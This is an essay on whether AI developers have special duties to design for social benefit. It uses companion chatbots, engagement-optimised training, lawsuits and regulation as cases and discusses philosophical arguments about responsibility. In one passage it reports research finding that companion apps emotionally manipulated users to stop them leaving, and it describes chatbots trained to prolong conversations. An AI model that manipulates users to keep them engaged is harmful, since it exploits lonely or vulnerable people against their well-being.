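# AI developers' duties to design for social benefit, and the limits of voluntary standards

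## The question, and the kinds of rule that apply to developers

Companies that build AI systems decide what those systems learn to pursue, and the decision affects many people who had no say in it. One debate in AI ethics is whether this gives the companies and their employees a duty to steer the technology toward the good of society. A second debate, in AI governance, is whether voluntary measures such as codes of ethics and company promises can get them to act on such a duty, or whether laws are needed.

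Companion chatbots are a convenient first case. These are apps that people talk to for company, often in the character of a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of one such app, Chai, kept users in conversation. They took a language model tuned on novels and trained a second model to score its replies. Paying people to judge the training examples would have been slow, so they used users' behaviour to label replies as good or bad. In the simplest version, a reply was good if the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30 percent.

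That label does not measure whether the conversation did the user any good. A reply that kept a lonely person up until three in the morning received the same label as one that amused somebody on a bus.

A company can also aim for something other than holding attention, or say that it does. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Chai's researchers tracked return visits too. Customers may return because they are satisfied or because they are hooked, and a company must measure something else as well to tell which.

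There is some evidence that the choice matters to users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran randomised trials with 3,534 people in Britain (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity directly, so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others kept their distance, and 2,028 of the participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, was greater among users of the relationship-seeking versions and grew over the month for all versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Developers commonly train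 models on ratings of brief exchanges, and such ratings overstate how much people will like this behaviour a month later.

The longer-run evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, another companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations are small, most of the original group did not answer the second survey, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already withdrawing from others. Still, time spent on an app looks like a poor measure of well-being. Yet *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes research in which many companion apps used emotional manipulation to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye, which sometimes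 raised engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold.

The question is what the builders of an AI system owe to its user, to the user's friends and family and, if the user is a child, to the parents. The builders in this case are an engineer who wrote the labelling rule, a manager who made retention the target, and a company that earns more when people stay. Here, an engineer is anyone who designs, trains or tests AI systems, whatever their job title. A developer is the company or laboratory, and managers decide on its behalf. "Builders" covers all three. The engineer can propose a better label but usually cannot decide what ships. The manager can change the target but then has to explain the lost revenue. The company can give up that revenue if it is willing to lose it to a competitor.

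### Three questions

Arguments about this case tend to treat three questions as one: whether developers have a special duty, what that duty requires, and what would make them fulfil it.

A special duty is a moral duty that someone has because of a role, relationship, ability or past act, and that people in general do not have. Whether developers have one is a question for moral philosophy. What the duty requires is a separate question. Someone could be sure that Chai owed its users something without knowing whether it owed them shorter conversations, a warning or a different product. What would make developers comply is largely a question of fact about incentives, enforcement and habit. The difference between knowing the right design and getting it adopted is similar to the distinction between the technical and social challenges in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial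 intelligence* (Baum, 2017).

Confusing these questions produces bad arguments on both sides. "Companies will ignore any code of ethics, so talk of their duties is empty" draws a moral conclusion from a fact about compliance. By the same reasoning, nobody would have a duty to keep promises to friends. "Engineers hold great power over the public, so the state must license them" leaves out whether licensing would work. Even when companies comply, the rule may target the wrong thing. A company could follow a rule requiring reminders to take a break and still train its model to prolong conversations.

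### Avoiding harm and producing benefit

The duty could be modest or very demanding, depending on whether it requires more than avoiding harm. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for people in computing, lists benefiting society and avoiding harm as separate principles and words both as obligations (ACM, 2018). The first is to contribute to society and human well-being, which includes using one's skills for the benefit of society. The second is to avoid harm, which the code defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust".

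A developer can always satisfy a pure duty to avoid harm by building nothing, but cannot satisfy a duty to benefit society that way. The duty to avoid harm also concerns particular people, those who would suffer, whereas a duty to benefit leaves open whom to help, how much, and how much the company must sacrifice to do it. A chatbot that leaves its users exactly as well off as before meets only the duty to avoid harm, so anyone who thinks its developer did something wrong must believe that developers also have a duty to benefit people.

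The line between withholding a benefit and doing harm is harder to draw once people depend on a product. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and they link the wider practice to shortages of therapists, poor insurance and stigma. Nobody designed or governs these systems as a form of care. A developer whose chatbot fails to point a user in crisis to a hotline may have withheld a benefit or done harm. Which it is seems to depend on whether the developer knew that people relied on the chatbot for emotional support, and whether it encouraged them to.

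The ambition to do more than avoid harm became known as "beneficial AI" in the mid-2010s. Its founding document was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Its signers, who included the three founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, observed that the field had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They asked for research aimed at "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as at greater capability. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, who also signed, used translation software to explain the point in *Artificial intelligence* (2015). The field calls a system useful when it performs a task well,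 he wrote, but that is different from having a good effect on the world, since cheaper translation also means less work for translators. Sandberg thought that builders should weigh such effects, but that handling them was "by no means solely the job of the scientist or programmer".

The letter recommended a research agenda but assigned no duties. Two years later, a conference at Asilomar, in California, went further. The ninth of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions", with both a responsibility and an opportunity to shape those implications. This responsibility is broad, since it extends to misuse by others. It is also vague, since a builder who shapes the implications slightly, or badly, has arguably met it. Another principle,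 that AI should benefit "as many people as possible", does not specify how much benefit is enough. The principles don't name anyone to check on the signers or set a penalty for noncompliance.

### From conscience to the courtroom

We can compare the rules that apply to developers by whether anyone checks compliance and whether there is a penalty for breaking them. The table lists eight kinds of rule in rough order of legal force.

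| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conscience | The individual | The individual | Guilt, sometimes a resignation |
| Code of ethics | A professional body or an employer | An ethics committee or a manager, usually after a complaint | A reprimand; at worst expulsion or dismissal |
| Company pledge | The company, sometimes at a government's prompting | The company, and outsiders as far as they can see in | Bad publicity; legal trouble if the promise misled customers |
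| Technical standard | Experts convened by a standards body | The company, or an auditor it hires | Loss of a certificate or of a claim to conform |
| International declaration | Governments | Usually nobody with formal powers | Diplomatic embarrassment |
| Treaty | Governments, which then ratify it | The other parties, often through a committee | A dispute between states; companies feel it through national law |
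| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or prosecutor, sometimes the injured person | Fines, orders or damages |
| Liability | Judges, building on earlier cases and statutes | A court, once somebody sues | Damages, after the harm |

Conscience is at the bottom of the list because no institution enforces it, though it is the only rule there that is present when an engineer decides how to label a reply. A code of ethics adds enforcement by colleagues. Under ACM's enforcement procedure, an individual can file a complaint, normally within 180 days, and the chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue it. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. At a full hearing, three-quarters of all the members of the governing council must vote for a sanction, and the proceedings stay largely confidential. The procedure applies only to ACM members, so it does not cover companies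 or engineers who never joined.

A company that makes a pledge writes the rule for itself and usually judges whether it has complied. Examples include OpenAI's statement about attention and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, including being helpful while "caring about the world". A government may prompt a pledge without making it law, as with the White House commitment of September 2026. *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), a policy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, makes the standard complaint that companies can quietly walk such commitments back when they get in the way of growth. That is true of any promise that only its maker can enforce, but it doesn't show that companies usually break their pledges, which would require evidence.

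Technical standards are more detailed and involve outside authors. One now covers the choice that Chai faced. In February 2026 the standards board of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved a recommended practice for AI systems that imitate empathy, including companions, assistants and "personal AI" (IEEE, 2026). About 70 experts spent 18 months on its 29 recommendations, according to *The first ethical standard for AI companions* by the Emotional AI Lab, whose head chaired the work. The lab's summary includes the instruction to "design for wellbeing, not time-on-app". Companies don't have to follow the document, but the lab offers it to courts as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. If judges accepted it as evidence, a voluntary document would help set the standard of care, which is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company when deciding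 whether a company was negligent.

Declarations and treaties are agreements between states, and developers are not parties to them. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised risks from advanced AI, is not legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it but leaves them considerable room to decide how they deal with private companies.

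A statute can apply directly to the company. California's law on companion chatbots gives people a private right of action, which lets them sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). Regulators can penalize companies too, as Italy did when it fined the companion app Replika 5 million euros under European data-protection law. Legislatures can also regulate design. Virginia lawmakers sent two chatbot bills for further study in 2026, and the *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the state's commission on technology and science, offers options for regulating design features but not content. Americans for Responsible Innovation found at the end of November 2026 that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

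Liability rules apply after someone has been harmed. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company after her 14-year-old son died. Moen (2026) summarizes the court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app company's website. The defendants argued that constitutional free speech protections barred every claim and that the app was not legally a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned design defects, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that reasoning, a court can examine a design decision much like Chai's.

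No court got that far with Character.AI. The parties settled, and Garcia permanently withdrew the case on 15 October 2026, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy. As of 25 October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The newer suits take a different legal approach. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists, by state, the eight attorneys general who announced separate but coordinated cases against OpenAI on 14 October. Moen classes these as consumer-protection cases. Consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers, so it is also the most likely way for a broken pledge to reach court.

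## Reasons to think AI developers have special duties

Judge Conway's ruling in the Character.AI case allowed a court to consider whether the app's design was defective. The moral question is wider, since a company can obey the law and still owe its users more care than a stranger does. Everyone has a duty not to endanger other people's children. Proponents of special duties think developers have further duties, such as looking for harms that nobody has complained about yet or giving up a profitable design.

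A special duty needs a ground, meaning some fact about developers that is not true of everyone. Contributing to an outcome isn't enough, because the company that supplied the electricity also contributed. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, notes generally that an account of special relationships has to exclude "mere causal proximity". Five facts about developers look like plausible grounds: they know more than other people, they control the design, they impose risks, people depend on them, and they have taken a good deal from the public.

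### Expertise

The argument from expertise concerns forward-looking responsibility, meaning a duty to bring about or prevent something, rather than blame for something that has already happened.

1. People who are better able than others to foresee and prevent a harm have a greater responsibility to do so.
2. People who design, train and test AI systems are better able than others to foresee and prevent some of the harms those systems cause.
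3. So they have a greater responsibility than others to foresee and prevent those harms.

The reasoning builds on *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), in which the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of getting things wrong. For example, a scientist who advises a government on face masks in a pandemic has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on whether it would be worse to recommend masks that don't work or to dismiss masks that do, and the scientist is in the best position to weigh the two mistakes. An engineer deciding whether a chatbot has passed enough tests for release to teenagers faces the same kind of choice.

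Douglas was writing about error, however, and Chai's labelling rule worked as its makers intended. To cover that case, the argument must extend to the side effects of systems that work. This seems reasonable, because the scientist was responsible for consequences that could be foreseen, and a side effect can be as foreseeable as a mistake. Someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have seen the risk but never looked is negligent.

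Premise 2, that AI experts can foresee more than others, is easier to doubt. A psychologist who has never written code could be better than an engineer at predicting how a companion app will affect a shy teenager. But the psychologist does not have the company's data and cannot run the app with one rule changed. In 2022, researchers commissioned by Twitter to study political bias in its ranking algorithm found that it amplified the political right more than the left. Outsiders would have struggled to do the same study. Developers' advantage therefore comes partly from knowledge and partly from access, and a company that lacks expertise in psychology can hire a psychologist.

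Outsiders also usually can't tell whether an expert could have foreseen a harm, which makes ignorance a convenient excuse. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, holds that ignorance is sometimes culpable, and that people who create new technologies for many users have a "huge responsibility" to assess the possible harms. On that view, a company can't avoid blame by choosing not to measure how its product affects users. If it can track how many days a week people use the product, it can also find out something about how they are doing.

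Expertise most clearly supports a duty to investigate, and to tell the public and policymakers what a system does. It does not give experts the right to decide what is good for everyone else. Programmers who built their own values into a widely used system could leave the public with less say than before.

### Control while change is cheap

Developers also decide how a system works before anyone has come to rely on it.

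1. Someone who can prevent a harm cheaply has a stronger duty to prevent it than people who could do so only at great cost.
2. The design of an AI system affects how people act and how their lives go, over and above what users choose to do with it.
3. Developers settle the design at a stage when changing it is cheap, and everybody faces a higher cost later.
4. So developers have a special duty to choose designs with these effects in mind.

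Many people would resist premise 2 because they think technology is neutral. According to the neutrality thesis, only the uses of a tool are good or bad, not the tool itself. Someone can use a knife to peel an orange or to kill somebody. The thesis may seem to imply that the user alone is responsible.

Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, offers one of the few full defences of the thesis that technology is value-neutral. As Miller (2021) reconstructs the argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could observe them there. They cannot, so artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that every human decision reflects somebody's values. Pitt discusses the low road bridges of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses made them low to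 keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who needed a bus to reach the beach. Historians dispute this story. Pitt asks where in the blueprint the racism is, and finds only the height, one number among many. Pitt also asks whose values an object would contain, since a university's football stadium may stand for prestige to the president and a career to the players.

Miller answers that people can identify values in objects by asking why a feature is there. For example, asking why an ordinary-looking city bench has bars between its seats reveals that they stop homeless people from lying down. Under Miller's proposed test, an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function and those features have no other reasonable justification. An object can embody a value even if people disagree about what it means, just as a banknote is still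 money if a few people doubt it.

Heyndels also rejects Pitt's argument but finds Miller's criticism unconvincing. Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong by describing the bridge as a mere physical object. An artifact is something people made for a purpose, and a proper description of it must mention its function. Historians and sociologists have ordinary methods for discovering functions, including ones that nobody intended. Heyndels can therefore say that a camera that tracks white faces but not Black ones goes against fairness, even if its makers meant no harm.

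Miller's test gives no clear result for Chai's labelling rule, because the company had another justification for it: users' behaviour supplied labels quickly. Heyndels's approach works better here, because the researchers stated that the rule was meant to keep people talking.

The case for special duties doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, though. Premise 2 is about effects, and Pitt can accept that low bridges stop buses. Even if people kill and guns don't, developers are people who choose what to build. Locating all values in people doesn't show that only users' values matter. Miller points out that arms companies use the neutrality thesis to avoid responsibility, and quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work. The thesis is right that users make choices too. Someone who writes a fraudulent letter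 with a chatbot is responsible for the fraud, whatever duties the developer had.

Premise 3 is about cost, and Miller's examples are mostly physical infrastructure. Planners could have made the New York subway accessible to people with disabilities when they first designed it, but doing so now would require digging up much of it. Old software can also be hard to replace, because the people who understood it have left. In 2016, computers from the 1970s still controlled the American nuclear arsenal, using eight-inch floppy disks.

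Unfortunately, developers know least about a technology's effects when it is easiest to change. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its makers don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses have come to rely on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Because of the dilemma, developers can't have a duty to predict everything correctly, but they still have a duty to learn sooner and to keep later changes practical. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement within a month. A single-session test would have misled a developer about that lead, while a month-long test could have revealed the decline before release.

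Some AI products are easier to change after release than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can alter it overnight. A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded, so Collingridge's problem applies to software too. Users' attachment also creates a kind of lock-in, because making a companion chatbot more distant after a month of daily conversation takes something away from people who have grown fond of it. Developers should therefore find out more about a release's likely effects when it would be harder to reverse.

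### Risks that people did not agree to

1. Someone who exposes others to a serious risk without their consent owes them reasonable precautions beforehand and an answer if harm follows.
2. AI developers expose people to serious risks without their consent.
3. So developers owe those people reasonable precautions and an answer if harm follows.

Consent is most clearly missing for people who never use the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Users have usually clicked through terms of service, but they have agreed to a risk only if they had some idea of what it was.

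Premise 1 requires only that people who put others at risk take precautions and answer for the risk, which drivers must do too. It doesn't require consent, so it isn't undermined by the objection that everybody puts everybody else at risk and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to consent first. The risks of driving are also more mutual. Most people endangered by cars travel by road themselves, whereas the parents of a Character.AI user put the company in no danger and get none of its revenue.

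The promise that someone will answer for what a system does is harder to defend when the system learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. Responsibility for an ordinary machine depends on control. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so answers for the results of normal use, while the manufacturer answers for defects. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and somebody loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Better engineering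 would not remove the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody can justly be blamed for some harms.

A chatbot whose developer fixes its weights before release is a somewhat easier case than the elevator, since the developer can test the same model that people will use. Part of the argument still applies, because a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned, and its developers have to work that out from its behaviour.

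Even if Matthias is right, the responsibility gap is smaller than it sounds. He grants in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, goes further, treating unpredictability as a reason for developers to think harder than other designers about what could go wrong.

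The chapter also replies directly to Matthias. In its example, a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure could come at any time, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. The same reasoning applies to anyone who knowingly uses an unpredictable system. The chapter's main candidates for responsibility are users, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. With a companion chatbot, the user is often the one who gets hurt, so the developer is the more natural candidate. This reply covers only harms that somebody foresaw or should have foreseen, and the chapter accepts that a gap may remain for the others.

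Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, tries to close the rest of the gap by distinguishing being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. A person is answerable for an action when others can reasonably ask for the reasons behind it. Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener calls this strict answerability because it doesn't require fault.

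The model case of strict answerability comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver is driving as carefully as anyone could and, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would still be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care, even if there is little to say. Strict answerability differs from strict liability, a legal rule that can make people pay however careful they were, because the driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

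Kiener's argument for this view starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and answering to the victim's parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, but says the argument is not conclusive.

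Applied to AI, the view implies that many people are responsible where Matthias found no one responsible. Kiener imagines a self-driving car with software written by an engineer named Carol. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused this alone. Carol and Dan are each responsible for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. Once testers, regulators, consultants and executives are included, the difficulty becomes practical, because the victims cannot question everyone and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that some people can volunteer to take responsibility, which makes it fair to hold them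 to it. A company could do so on behalf of its staff.

Kiener also thinks that a fair system of answering would leave little need for blame, except where the answers revealed fault. That seems optimistic, since parents who have lost a child would probably want the design changed as well as explained. More importantly, Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI is obliged to guard against its usual risks. Strict answerability is about what follows from that obligation when things go wrong. It can help to close Matthias's gap, but it gives no independent reason to think that developers have a special duty.

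### Dependence

1. People have special responsibilities to protect the interests of others who are especially vulnerable to their choices.
2. Many people who use AI systems, or live with the effects, are especially vulnerable to developers' choices.
3. So developers have a special responsibility to protect those people's interests.

The first premise is roughly the political theorist Robert Goodin's vulnerability principle, as the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle* states it. Goodin used the principle in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) to argue that people owe duties to many people besides those to whom they have made promises or other commitments.

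Premise 2 is plausible because users know little about how a chatbot is influencing them. They cannot see that the reply on the screen was chosen over several others because it was more likely to get a response. The developer may not be able to interpret the model's weights either, but it can compare versions over thousands of conversations. Users can leave, but someone who confides in a chatbot because they have no therapist is less free to do so than someone who only uses it to tidy up emails and depends on its developer very little.

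Voluntarists reject premise 1 because they hold that people acquire special duties only by taking them on, as when they make a promise or sign a contract. The post *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* presents this view as the main rival to Goodin's. Voluntarism is appealing because special duties are burdens, and if others could impose them on us simply by coming to depend on us, we would lose some control over our own lives. For example, if thousands of lonely people began to confide in a translation app, it would seem unfair if their reliance on it obliged the company to provide counselling.

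Goodin replies, in a passage quoted in the post *Promises and Contracts*, that even promises bind people because of the vulnerability they create. A patient who accepts a friend's promise of a lift to hospital makes no other plans, so breaking the promise is wrong because it leaves the patient stuck. On this view, agreement is just one of several ways to make others vulnerable. This is probably only part of the truth, since a promise seems to bind even when the other person never counted on it.

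A better reply accepts the voluntarist principle and argues that developers have met it. Companies choose to release companion apps. Someone who opens a restaurant has to keep the kitchen clean, even if they only agreed to cook. Similarly, a company that advertises an app as a friend invites people to rely on it, and so takes on some responsibility for the results. The translation company has not invited that reliance, although it may have to warn people once it learns how they are using its product.

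Voluntarism is a stronger objection to a duty to benefit people than to a duty to operate safely, because choosing to run a business plausibly commits a company to running it safely but not to improving society. A voluntarist would say that a duty to improve society requires a further commitment. Some developers have made one, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude, and an engineer who joins a professional body may accept a code that puts public safety first. Developers who have made no such commitment could say that they owe society only what everyone else does.

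The vulnerability principle also doesn't single out developers. In *Vulnerability*, Tronto describes Goodin's argument as a justification for welfare spending and calls it consequentialist, meaning it judges duties by their results. If the aim is to protect vulnerable people, the duty should fall on whoever can protect them best. For a child with a companion app, that might be a parent or the state as well as the company.

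### Benefits taken from the public

1. People who accept large benefits from the efforts of others owe them a fair return.
2. AI developers have accepted large benefits from the public's writing, research and trust.
3. So developers owe the public a fair return.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. Chai drew on novels and on labels its users supplied without pay. Much of the research behind neural networks came from universities, often with public money. People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a company they distrusted.

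The philosopher Robert Nozick attacked a version of premise 1 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a man's neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and each take a day to entertain everyone. The man has enjoyed listening, but Nozick thought he need not give up a day when his turn comes, because people can't put someone in debt by giving him benefits he never asked for. Developers, by contrast, went looking for text and built products out of it. But scientists who publish a method usually mean others to use it freely, and developers pay taxes and sometimes licence fees. Whatever debt remains is limited, and it's not clear why a company should repay it through the design of its products instead of in money.

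Customers' trust is another reason to think AI developers have special duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists the recipients' expectations among the grounds philosophers have proposed for such duties. A company that wins customers by encouraging them to trust it owes them the conduct it led them to expect, and a donation can't replace that conduct.

### What kind of duty, and whose

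Imposing risk supports only a duty not to harm, so a developer who removed the danger would owe nothing further on that ground. Expertise and control also mainly support this duty. Being able to do good is a reason to do it, but if ability alone created a duty to benefit society, every rich or talented person would have the same duty, and it would not be special to developers.

Dependence on a system also supports a duty to benefit people, but only those who depend on it. For example, a developer that has encouraged lonely people to rely on a chatbot should make sure the chatbot mentions a crisis line when one of them needs it. Only the benefits that developers have taken from the public support a duty to society as a whole, and that argument leaves open how much they owe and in what form. So unless a developer has promised to steer AI toward the good of society, the case for a duty to do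 so is weaker than the case for a duty not to endanger people.

Control, risk and accepted benefits give companies stronger duties than they give employees. The company decides what to release, holds the data and keeps the revenue, while an engineer may have written one part of a system that a colleague would otherwise have written. Dependence also creates duties mainly for companies, because users rely on the product and rarely know which people built it. Of the five grounds, expertise applies most directly to individuals. An engineer who understands how a labelling rule will affect users has that knowledge whatever the employer decides, and keeps it after changing jobs.

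## Whether the duty reaches the individual engineer

If a company has a duty not to train its companion chatbot in ways that harm lonely users, it doesn't follow that each of its employees has the same duty. An orchestra that has sold tickets to a symphony ought to perform it, but an oboist can't perform a symphony alone and so can owe only a part, such as turning up and playing the oboe line. An engineer's part in the company's duty might be to write a better labelling rule, or to tell a manager what the current one does. Many engineers doubt that they owe even this much, because so many other people worked on the product, or because somebody else would have done the work anyway.

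### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision in different ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were programmers' habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, people's habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ability to own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

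The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how hard it can be to hold one engineer responsible for harm. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware locks that protected patients on an earlier model, and hospital staff had got used to obscure error messages that rarely meant anything serious. A programmer could reasonably say that the locks should have been there, and whoever left them out could reasonably say that the code should have worked.

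Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that organisations can be responsible for an outcome, but he also keeps the ordinary tests for individuals. People are responsible if something they did or failed to do helped to cause the outcome, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He objects to blaming only the organisation because a reckless manager and a junior tester would then be equally guilty or equally innocent. He also objects to blaming only individuals, since this would punish some who could not have prevented the outcome.

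These tests rule out more excuses than one might expect. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive who did not foresee which drilling team would skip which safety step. The executive is still not excused, because they should have known that such mistakes are likely when everyone has strong incentives to hurry. Similarly, an engineer who trains a chatbot to maximise replies is not excused merely because they could not predict which user would stop sleeping.

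People who say "I had no choice" usually had one but disliked all the options, like Aristotle's sea captain who throws the cargo overboard to save the ship. The captain still chose, and we should judge his choice against the alternatives he realistically had. An engineer may be unable to delay a launch, but can usually write down what the tests did not cover.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. No single engineer caused "the effects of companion chatbots on lonely people", but one may well have decided to count a reply at three in the morning as a success, and a manager may have chosen not to check that decision.

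Even so, individual faults often don't account for the whole harm. Thompson concedes that after a disaster such as an oil spill, we could blame everyone who made a mistake as much as they deserved, and the damage would still be out of proportion to what any of them did. Some of the responsibility must then rest with the organisation or the people who designed it.

### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

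Individual engineers are morally responsible for the systems they help build, according to The Rules, a short statement that a group of computer ethicists and others began in 2010. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012) reproduce its five rules in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* and report that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. Under Rule 1, anyone who designs, builds or deploys a computing artifact is morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and shares that responsibility with people who knowingly use it. Rule 2 adds that this shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", meaning that one person's responsibility does not shrink because more people join the project.

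Kiener reached the same conclusion about Carol's software and Dan's tyres. The Rules state the principle without arguing for it, but ordinary cases support it. If two people steal a piano by carrying it out of a house together, each is fully responsible for the theft. The intuition that responsibility divides probably comes from thinking about compensation, which does divide. If a court awards a family a million dollars, whatever one defendant pays reduces what the others owe.

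Under Rule 2, however, people answer for an artifact's effects only as far as they could reasonably foresee them. An engineer who sees one component and never hears about its users can foresee little, so a company could reduce its engineers' responsibility by telling them less. Rule 4 partly prevents this by requiring a reasonable effort to take account of the setting in which people will use the artifact, including the customs and laws there.

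The same reasoning applies to code written by an AI model. An engineer who approves such code and puts it into a product has deployed it, and Rule 1 covers people who deploy an artifact as well as those who design it. If the engineer didn't foresee what the code would do because they never read or tested it, their ignorance looks negligent.

### "Someone else will build it"

Engineers are often right that a refusal would not stop the project. Thompson objects that if this excuses one person, it excuses everyone who could have taken that person's place, and nobody would be responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no substitute been available.

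This covers responsibility after the work is done, but not whether an engineer should take a job. An engineer might accept the responsibility and still wonder what refusing the job would achieve. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a famous example of this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist, has poor health, small children and few prospects. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal.

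A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, seems bound to tell George to take the weapons job. Williams thought this was wrong. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever doing so would produce better consequences attacks his integrity. A critic can reply that the weapons' future victims have more at stake than George does, and would prefer that he take the job instead of a more zealous chemist.

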